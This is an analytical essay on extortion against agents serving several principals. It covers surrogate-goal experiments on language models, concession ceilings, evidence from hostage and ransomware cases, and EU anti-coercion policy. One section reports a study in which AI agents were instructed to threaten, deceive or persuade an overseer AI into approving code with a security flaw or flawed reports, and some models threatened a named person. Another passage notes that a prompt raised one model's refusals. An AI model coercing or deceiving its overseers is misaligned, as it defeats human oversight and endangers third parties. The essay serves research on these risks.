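The model had to give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each version to estimate how likely it was to give in. They first had to adjust the instructions because some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

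They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat burned money as it would treat money spent on hurting the user.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered the ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know when it responds that the real threat is harmless.
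- The last method is the same, except that the researchers fine-tune the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order held across the models tested. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

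An agent that dislikes burned money might also waste effort preventing fires that nobody is using as a threat. To check this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons. The three-step method changed the probability that a model would act to save the money by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10 if it couldn't.

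The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. It lowered some models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on ability, and neither made models give in more to pointless threats. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the three-step method overall.

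The experiments have clear limits. The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The model refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In every scenario, the target could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. The threats were part of a written story, so the tests can't show whether a real extortioner would believe in the surrogate and choose to threaten it. The researchers instructed the model to work solely for one user, so none of the tests involved a combined agent.

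Oesterheld and colleagues point out that with three parties it is less obvious which surrogate threat corresponds to an ordinary threat, because the ordinary threat may harm someone whom the surrogate threat would not. An agent that acts for several principals has this problem whenever one act would harm more than one of them.

### Should the surrogate belong to S or to the whole agent?

The designer could put the surrogate into S's utility, so that S's utility falls by 40 for each unit the extortioner spends on platinum, or she could subtract 4 per unit directly from the agent's weighted sum. With S's weight at 0.1, the two methods give the same ceiling.

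A surrogate in S's utility and one in the agent's sum have different effects when the weights change. If S's weight falls to 0.05, averting a 5-unit threat to cause suffering is worth only 10 units to the agent. The value of a surrogate in S's utility falls too, but one in the agent's sum still lets the extortioner demand 20. If S's weight instead rises to 0.31, as it did when Critch's rule rewarded S for predicting the threat, averting the suffering is worth about 62. Protecting the surrogate in the agent's sum is still worth only 20, so the extortioner goes back to threatening S.

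But if a surrogate belongs only to S, threatening it puts no pressure on the other principals. In the three-principal trust, causing suffering had a leverage ratio of 5.8 when R and L disliked it too. A surrogate that copies only S's losses has a ratio of 4, so the extortioner has no reason to threaten it instead. Baumann describes the same problem in a family whose members all want Alice to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, Bob can put pressure on the whole family only by threatening Alice's life.

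Giving the whole trust a single surrogate with a ratio of 5.8 would also give every outsider as much leverage as the most dangerous one. An outsider whose best threat was a smear campaign, with a ratio of 1.2, could instead threaten to buy platinum and demand almost five times as much.

Baumann's rule for choosing a surrogate to suit the circumstances avoids this, and the three-step method shows how it might work. When an outsider threatens to waste 5 units on platinum, the agent asks what else she could have threatened at that cost, and responds as it would have responded to that threat. Each principal's losses then count at that principal's current weight, and any floor on S's utility applies as usual. The method works under other rules too. If a majority would have voted not to pay for the hens, it also votes not to pay for the platinum. But the agent has to know what the outsider could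 have done, and she has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

### How much the surrogate must count

Suppose the extortioner knows how the agent will respond and chooses the threat that gains her the most. If the threat costs her 5 units, the result depends on how much the agent dislikes the platinum.

| Weighted loss per unit spent on platinum | What she threatens | Ceiling | S's loss if the agent refuses |
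| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Suffering | 20 | 200 |
| 4 | Either | 20 | 200 or 0 |
| 4.2 | Platinum | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | Platinum | 30 | 0 |

If platinum is harder to use against the agent than suffering, the extortioner ignores it and nothing changes. If it is easier, S is safe from the extortioner's threat, but everyone can lose more, with A and S each losing up to 30 units instead of 20. To draw threats away from S while adding as little as possible to these losses, the agent must dislike the platinum only slightly more than the suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise recommends making surrogate threats slightly easier for the extortioner to use than equally effective real ones.

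The threatener gains less from a surrogate that is easier to threaten if she has to bargain. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses the Nash bargaining solution, with the disagreement point being that she carries out the threat. If the threat is fully credible, the target pays half the difference between its own loss and the threatener's cost. With a loss of 20 and a cost of 5, the target pays 7.5. If threatening the surrogate, platinum, causes the same loss at a cost of only 1, the payment rises to 9.5.

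A small premium may not be enough for an extortioner who doubts that the surrogate is real. Suppose she is certain to get 20 units by threatening suffering. If she threatens platinum instead and the surrogate is a ruse, the agent refuses and she loses 5 units carrying out her threat.

| Her confidence in the surrogate | Payment needed to draw her to platinum |
| --- | --- |
| 95 per cent | about 21.3 |
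| 80 per cent | about 26.3 |
| 50 per cent | 45 |

The designer could lower what the agent will pay in response to real threats instead of raising what it will pay in response to threats about platinum. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it. For example, the agent might pay up to 20 units when threatened over platinum but only 19 when threatened with suffering. A would prefer this because its losses don't rise. S has more reason to worry, since an extortioner who has never heard of the surrogate may demand 20 units, be refused and cause the full 200 units of harm.

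The right price also differs for each extortioner. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, lists private information as a main obstacle, because neither side may know how attractive the two threats are to the other. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, points out that even if both sides know how uncertain they are, it is hard to stay neutral and still draw every threat to the surrogate. Suppose that half of all extortioners could get 10 units by threatening S, the other half could get 30, and the trust can't tell them apart. If the trust will pay just over 10 for platinum, those who could get 30 still threaten S. If it will pay just over 30, nobody threatens S, but the extortioners who could have got only 10 can now demand three times as much.

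### Who pays for the platinum

When the agent concedes to a threat against the surrogate, it pays from the pool, so A and S each lose 20 to prevent something neither of them minds. Once the letter arrives, both would rather the agent refused. A would want the agent to keep a commitment to refuse, but both principals might agree to break a commitment to pay over the surrogate, so the extortioner will doubt that commitment unless the agent can ignore them. S has the strongest reason to let the agent pay, because after one broken promise the extortioner will threaten suffering in the next letter.

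The agent has to be able to concede as much over platinum, the surrogate, as it would have conceded over suffering. A may suggest that concessions over platinum should come only out of S's 10 units, since the scheme exists for S's benefit. The extortioner could then get at most 10 by threatening platinum, so she would go back to threatening suffering for 20. S can still compensate A separately for any extra loss, as long as this doesn't affect how much the agent concedes.

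Suppose the surrogate raises the payment from 20 to 21, and the agent fails to pay with probability x, perhaps because a message is lost. S gains on average when x is above about 0.5 per cent, and the weighted sum rises on average when x is above about 5 per cent. A loses up to 1 unit either way. If x is 2 per cent, S could pay A that unit from money outside the pool and still be about 2 units better off.

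A has more to gain if the agent combines the surrogate with a refusal policy. If extortioners carry out threats against S 15 per cent of the time despite the policy, A has to pay S at least 10 units to accept the policy. If the surrogate diverts half of those threats to platinum, S loses 15 on average by refusing, which is less than the 20 it would lose by conceding, so A needn't pay anything. The agent must refuse both kinds of threat equally, because if it still paid to prevent suffering, extortioners would go back to threatening S. Some threats will be hard to divert, though, since a person who hasn't heard that the trust refuses to pay probably hasn't heard about the platinum either.

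## Compare with governments, firms and AI agents under threat

Governments, companies and alliances also act for many people, and outsiders threaten them often enough to leave records. If they resemble the combined agent in the calculations, we would expect extortioners to target the member whose harm the group finds hardest to bear, and to demand more from groups with larger pools. We would also expect groups to abandon their refusal policies when the harm to one member is great enough. None of these bodies adds up utilities, so the records can support these predictions but can't settle whether they are true.

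### A pledge that depends on the hostage

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the order of moves. The government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which sets the chance that an abduction fails. The terrorists attempt an abduction only if they expect to gain from it. If they capture somebody, the government concedes or refuses. When the government pledges never to negotiate, it doesn't know how much it will lose by refusing, because it doesn't know who the hostage will be.

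Let s be the chance that an abduction succeeds and q the chance that the government then concedes. The terrorists gain m from a concession and n from a refusal, and they lose l if the abduction fails. They attack when

s × (q × m + (1 − q) × n) > (1 − s) × l.

Suppose that m is 20, n is −5, l is 10 and s is 0.8. The terrorists then attack only if q is above 0.3. Suppose also that the government loses 50 if it concedes, including the damage to its reputation. If it refuses, it loses 20 for nine out of ten potential hostages and 200 for the tenth, so it concedes only for the tenth. Terrorists who seize people at random would win a concession one time in ten, which is too rarely for them to attack. Terrorists who can choose the tenth person would win a concession every time they seized her. To deter them, the government would have to guard her so well that more than two in three attempts fail.

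Economists call such a pledge *time-inconsistent*, because the government may later have good reason to break a pledge it had good reason to make. A combined agent that relies on its reputation has the same weakness. In the example with A and S, a reputational loss of 20 from paying was enough to make the agent refuse when the threatened harm to S was 200. If the harm is 300, the weighted loss from refusing is 30, and the agent will pay up to 10 units. No fixed loss of reputation can stop an extortioner who can keep raising the harm. Lapan and Sandler's analysis points to firmer restraints, such as a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for conceding.

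The pledge can also fail to deter attacks even when the government keeps it. If the terrorists value publicity or martyrdom, n may be positive. If n is 3 in the example, they attack even when they are certain the government will refuse.

Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that abandoned their pledges. Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. The schoolchildren fit the model better than the Americans, one of whom was a priest who ran a Catholic charity's office in Lebanon. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) traces the American policy to 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum murdered the US ambassador and his deputy. Rank alone evidently doesn't determine what a hostage is worth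 to a government. To test the model properly, somebody would have to estimate each hostage's value before knowing whether the government conceded, because otherwise every concession looks like proof that the hostage was valuable enough.

### Whom kidnappers take

Some kidnappers have looked for the most valuable victim. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil seized the American ambassador and won the release of 15 prisoners. Kidnapping the German ambassador in June 1970 won the release of 40, and kidnapping the Swiss ambassador that December won the release of 70. Kidnapping diplomats threatened Brazil's relations with other countries as well as the victims' lives.

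Kidnappings in Argentina support the prediction that richer targets face larger demands. According to Jenkins, the government took a hard line after the first kidnappings, so the guerrillas turned to companies. They first demanded food for the poor, then cash, and the amounts soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could raise more than a million dollars, while Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much. When companies withdrew their foreign staff, the kidnappers took local employees instead. The family trust would have the same problem if it expelled S.

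Extortioners also change methods when one becomes harder. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. Protection can also push attacks from one country to another. If two countries buy protection separately and neither has citizens in the other, each gains by making the other the easier target, and both spend too much. If their citizens face equal risks everywhere, both spend too little, because neither counts the protection it gives to the other's citizens. An agent acting for both would count all of these effects.

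But many kidnappers don't choose their victims carefully. Jenkins cites a 2015 report by Loertscher and Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which found that jihadist groups often took whoever they came across. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, and most of these appear to be the work of criminal gangs seeking money. The ranking of threats by leverage ratio applies only to extortioners who plan and know their targets.

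The Argentine companies also had money separate from the government's. When one target refused, the kidnappers found another with a reason to pay. A combined agent controls only the common pool, so if it refuses and S has savings elsewhere, the extorter may demand payment from S instead.

### Do concessions cause more kidnappings?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a statistical model that looks for changes in the rate of kidnappings over time, with data from 1978 to 2013. They compared three groups of countries, two of which overlap. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers won concessions:

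| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| United Kingdom | 10.9 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8 per cent | 21.1 per cent |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2 per cent | 23.8 per cent |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that the kidnappers' successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period. In an earlier study, *Hostage taking* (2009), Brandt and Sandler also found that, of the factors they examined, past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

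In Jenkins's account, the 87 per cent figure is an estimate of the increase that the United States and Britain avoided by holding to their policy. Nobody can observe that increase directly. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) instead presents the figure as the gap between countries that paid and countries that didn't. Even the United States and Britain are not pure cases of refusal, since kidnappers won something in about a tenth of the incidents involving their citizens, sometimes from other governments.

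New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches a different conclusion. It covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States had the most hostages, 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. Jenkins, using a different database, found no clear link either, and RAND's research in the 1970s found no persuasive evidence that refusal deters kidnappers.

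These counts don't refute Brandt and colleagues. If twice as many Americans as French people worked in dangerous places, 225 American hostages would mean a lower rate of kidnapping than 143 French ones. Following each group over time only partly avoids this problem. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in former French North Africa after 2001, and Jenkins notes that continental Europeans were easier to reach there, so kidnappings of Europeans might have risen even if their governments had never paid. Jenkins also thinks that catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions, and this would hide the policy's effect in a simple comparison.

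The evidence is better on how much a government's refusal to concede harms the hostage. New America found that 81 per cent of hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain) held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with 33 per cent of British hostages and 25 per cent of Americans. Part of the gap must come from the jihadists' particular hatred of the United States, but refusal probably explains some of it.

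Sandler told Horner that each concession leads to roughly one more abduction. Combined with New America's figures, this estimate gives a rough test of whether refusal saves hostages overall. Suppose a government that concedes fails to free 19 per cent of its hostages, and each release leads to r further kidnappings. Counting these later victims, it fails to free 0.19 / (1 − 0.81 × r) hostages per original kidnapping. If r is 1, that is one hostage, compared with 0.75 for a government that refuses and attracts no further kidnappings. If r is 0.5, it is about 0.32. The policies break even when r is about 0.92, or about 0.74 if hatred of the United States explains half of the gap in releases.

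The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below these figures. But even if refusal saves hostages overall, it leaves the current hostage worse off, as it does S once somebody has decided to carry out a threat. The analogy is imperfect because future hostages, who gain from the refusal, run the same kind of risk as the current one, whereas in the pool of 100 units, A gains money while S bears the harm.

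### Ransomware and other people's data

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files until the victim pays for a key. Many attackers also steal the files and threaten to publish them. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 attacks between 2019 and 2023, using the records of the Dutch police and a company that helps victims respond. The victim paid in 119 of them, about a quarter.

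The concession ceiling assumes a single demand that the agent can accept or refuse, but ransomware gangs usually bargain. Meurs and colleagues also analysed 237 published negotiations with 23 gangs:

| Messages exchanged | Gang offered a discount | Average discount | Victim paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 11–25 | 23 per cent | 23 per cent | 5 per cent |
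| 26–50 | 46 per cent | 42 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 51–100 | 73 per cent | 50 per cent | 44 per cent |
| More than 100 | 86 per cent | 65 per cent | 46 per cent |

Victims who intend to pay have more to talk about, so this doesn't show that talking makes victims pay. In the police and company records, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment. Victims who could restore their files from backups were also much less likely to negotiate or pay. Like a floor, a backup limits the victim's losses, but it avoids a floor's drawbacks because it reduces the harm itself.

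Insured victims can pay with other people's money, so attackers should demand more from them. Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that insured victims paid more often, but attackers gave them smaller discounts. The University of Twente, reporting on research into 481 Dutch cases, says that insured victims paid up to 2.8 times as much, but no more often. We would expect this if attackers raise their price until it uses up the extra willingness to pay. However, insured organisations may differ from uninsured ones in other ways, and the data omit attacks that reached neither the police nor the company.

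Meurs suggests another effect of pooling in TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*. Firms that supply computer services pay particularly large ransoms, perhaps because an attack on one supplier also disables many of its clients. Each client adds a harm to the sum in the formula for the ceiling, though the attacker has to break in only once.

Data theft is closer to a threat against one sensitive principal. According to Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?*, victims in the Dutch cases paid 40 per cent of the time when attackers had stolen data and 25 per cent of the time when they hadn't. Meurs and colleagues found no separate effect of theft on payment once they accounted for backups, negotiation and other factors. But attackers who had stolen data were more willing to negotiate and gave smaller discounts.

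In October 2022, criminals stole the records of about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer, and demanded roughly a dollar for each. When Medibank refused to pay, they chose which records to publish, and the first files they released included lists of people treated for addiction and a file about terminated pregnancies. They had based the ransom on the total number of customers, but they pressured Medibank through the few with the most to fear.

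Medibank kept to its policy of refusing despite the harm to those customers. It had doubted that paying would stop the criminals from publishing the data. If a payment ends the threat only with probability v, the agent should pay at most v times the usual ceiling, so a ceiling of 20 units falls to 2 when v is one in ten. Payment worked more often than one time in ten for the victims in the Dutch records. Of the 119 who paid, only 3 never received a key, but another 8 received one that worked badly at first, and at least 9 faced further demands. One organisation paid 10,000 euros and then learned that the attacker wanted about 1.3 million.

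Medibank's customers were not its principals in the full sense. An insurer has legal duties to its customers and may lose business after a leak, but it has no duty to weigh each customer's fear in its decisions. A combined agent that included the customers on agreed terms might have paid the ransom, but only if it trusted the criminals to delete the data.

### Pressure on one member of an alliance

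In November 2021, Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, with "Taiwanese" in its name instead of the more common "Taipei". China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, downgraded relations with Lithuania. The next month, Lithuanian exporters could no longer get their goods through Chinese customs. Lithuania sold little to China directly, but multinational companies also came under pressure to stop using Lithuanian parts. Chinese officials denied that they had ordered a boycott.

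China had reason to choose Lithuania because Lithuania had made the decision China wanted reversed. The rest of the European Union couldn't concede on Lithuania's behalf, but the pressure on multinationals gave firms in other member states a reason to want it to back down. Losses to the majority might have led the minority to concede, whereas in the family trust the minority's fear leads the majority to pay.

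The European Commission proposed its Anti-Coercion Instrument in December 2021, and it came into force two years later. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to interfere in a choice that belongs to the EU or one of its members. The Commission examines the case, usually for no more than four months, and the member states then decide whether it amounts to coercion. If negotiation fails, the EU can retaliate as a whole, for instance with tariffs or limits on investment and access to public contracts.

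Like retaliation against the barn owner, this would lower the extortioner's leverage ratio by raising her costs. The voting rule also makes it harder to block the defence by frightening one country. A finding of coercion needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single member can veto it. An extortioner could still pressure a few large members that together could block it.

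In 2025, some governments, including France's, raised the possibility of using the instrument in the EU's tariff dispute with the United States, but the EU settled without using it. In January 2026, Donald Trump threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, that opposed his plans to acquire Greenland. President Macron of France called for the EU to activate the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days, before the EU had used it, so it is unclear how much the prospect of retaliation mattered.

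The EU is a less unified agent than the trust. Its members share a trade policy but keep their own treasuries and foreign policies, so each can often make a concession that the others oppose. The instrument can make coercion more expensive, but it can't stop a frightened member from conceding something that it alone controls.

### Threats between AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether AI agents built on language models can influence one another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In three of their settings, one agent had to get a second agent, the overseer, to approve something that broke the rules: a product feature with gaps in data protection, code with a security flaw, or a research report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan.

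In the coercion runs, the first agent had tools it could use to make threats. For example, it could file reports against the overseer or make trouble for a named person. In the research setting, that person was Dr Mara Ellison, a fictional scientist whose tenure depended on the publication. The agent had to discover this leverage itself. When it used its tools against the overseer or the named person, the overseer received an alert, and so had reason to believe further threats.

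Smith and colleagues tested six models as the first agent and three as the overseer, with 100 runs for each pair in each scenario and 100 control runs. Across the three scenarios, telling the first agent to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points above the controls. The rise was about 15 points in runs where the agent did coerce and followed all its other instructions. Telling it to deceive raised the rate by 31 points, and telling it to persuade raised it by 19.

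| Setting | Rise in approvals when told to coerce |
| --- | --- |
| Data protection review | none detectable |
| Code review | 13.9 points |
| Research report review | 8.6 points |

Threats may have caused little of even this small rise. A control run ended with the overseer's first decision, while an agent in a coercion run could continue after a rejection and so had more chances to succeed. The rise was also largest in code review, where policy required the overseer to ignore business pressure, and absent in data protection, where the overseer had the most room for judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever made threats in these settings, yet it won approval in 18 per cent of runs, the same rate as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98 per cent of its runs.

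Three of the models, including Kimi K2.6, used a tool that put the named person at greater risk in 64 to 91 per cent of their coercion runs. No overseer gave the threats as a reason for approving. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and said it had no bearing on the assessment 77 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues suggest that the overseers who approved may have responded only to the arguments that came with the threats, or that the arguments may have given them a respectable excuse to give in.

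In a fourth setting, two assistants tried to arrange a meeting for their users. The coercing assistant got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent in the controls. But 44.7 per cent of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users than a compromise. The coercion runs also allowed fewer messages than the controls, so some might have reached agreement with a higher limit.

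Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the first agent had more power over its overseer than most real systems would allow, and that they didn't control for models noticing they were in a test. A bigger problem for applying the results to a combined agent is that Dr Ellison was not the overseer's principal. The overseer's job was to apply the rules, and nobody had told it how much weight to give her career. It may therefore have refused because it had a firm policy, gave her interests little weight or suspected that she didn't exist. Even the scheduling assistants had only one principal each.

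### A test with several principals

No published experiment seems to vary the weights an agent gives to several principals while someone threatens one of them. This would not be hard to test. An agent could manage 100 units for A and S, with instructions that state their weights and how much each loses from every outcome. An outsider would threaten S with a harm of 200 and demand a sum that varies between runs. The agent's measured ceiling would be the demand it accepts in half the runs.

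By repeating this at different weights, researchers could find out which rule the agent actually follows:

| Rule | S's weight 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Weighted majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Protect the worst-off | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate budgets in proportion to weight | 1 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Refuse all threats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

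The figures assume that the threat is certain, that both principals value each unit at 1, and that nobody can pay more than the pool. An agent might also follow no consistent rule, and its ceiling could then depend on how the researchers worded the threat.

The test would need several controls. In one, an accident would threaten S with the same harm, and the agent could pay to prevent it. An agent that pays to prevent the accident but not to satisfy the extortioner has a refusal policy, while one that pays for neither cares too little about S. Other runs would have the agent act for A alone or S alone, to check that the combined agent never concedes when both would refuse. Researchers could also multiply all of S's utilities by ten and divide S's weight by ten. These changes cancel out in the weighted sum, so a different answer would mean the agent was reacting to large numbers or alarming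 words. Every run should allow the same number of messages, which would avoid the problem with Smith and colleagues' controls.

To test Lapan and Sandler's prediction, the researchers could instruct the agent to refuse all threats and then raise the harm to S from 200 to 2,000 and 20,000. If the policy were reliable, the agent would refuse at all three levels. If it conceded at some level, they could check whether a larger weight for S made it concede at a lower one.

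A second AI agent could play the extortioner. If it is told about the family trust's three principals and the cost of each threat, it should threaten to cause suffering when S's weight is 0.1 and switch to threatening a smear campaign when that weight falls to 0.02. If it chose suffering at both weights, cutting S's weight would protect S less than the calculations suggest, because some extortioners would keep threatening S even when doing so was no longer profitable.

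One version of the test, with five weights, eight demands and 100 runs of each combination, would take 4,000 runs per model. This is feasible, since Smith and colleagues collected more than 52,000 usable transcripts from their first four settings. The results would apply to weights written into a prompt, but an agent that learned its principals' values in training might have no explicit weights to change. Researchers would have to infer how it weighs its principals from its choices when nobody was making threats.
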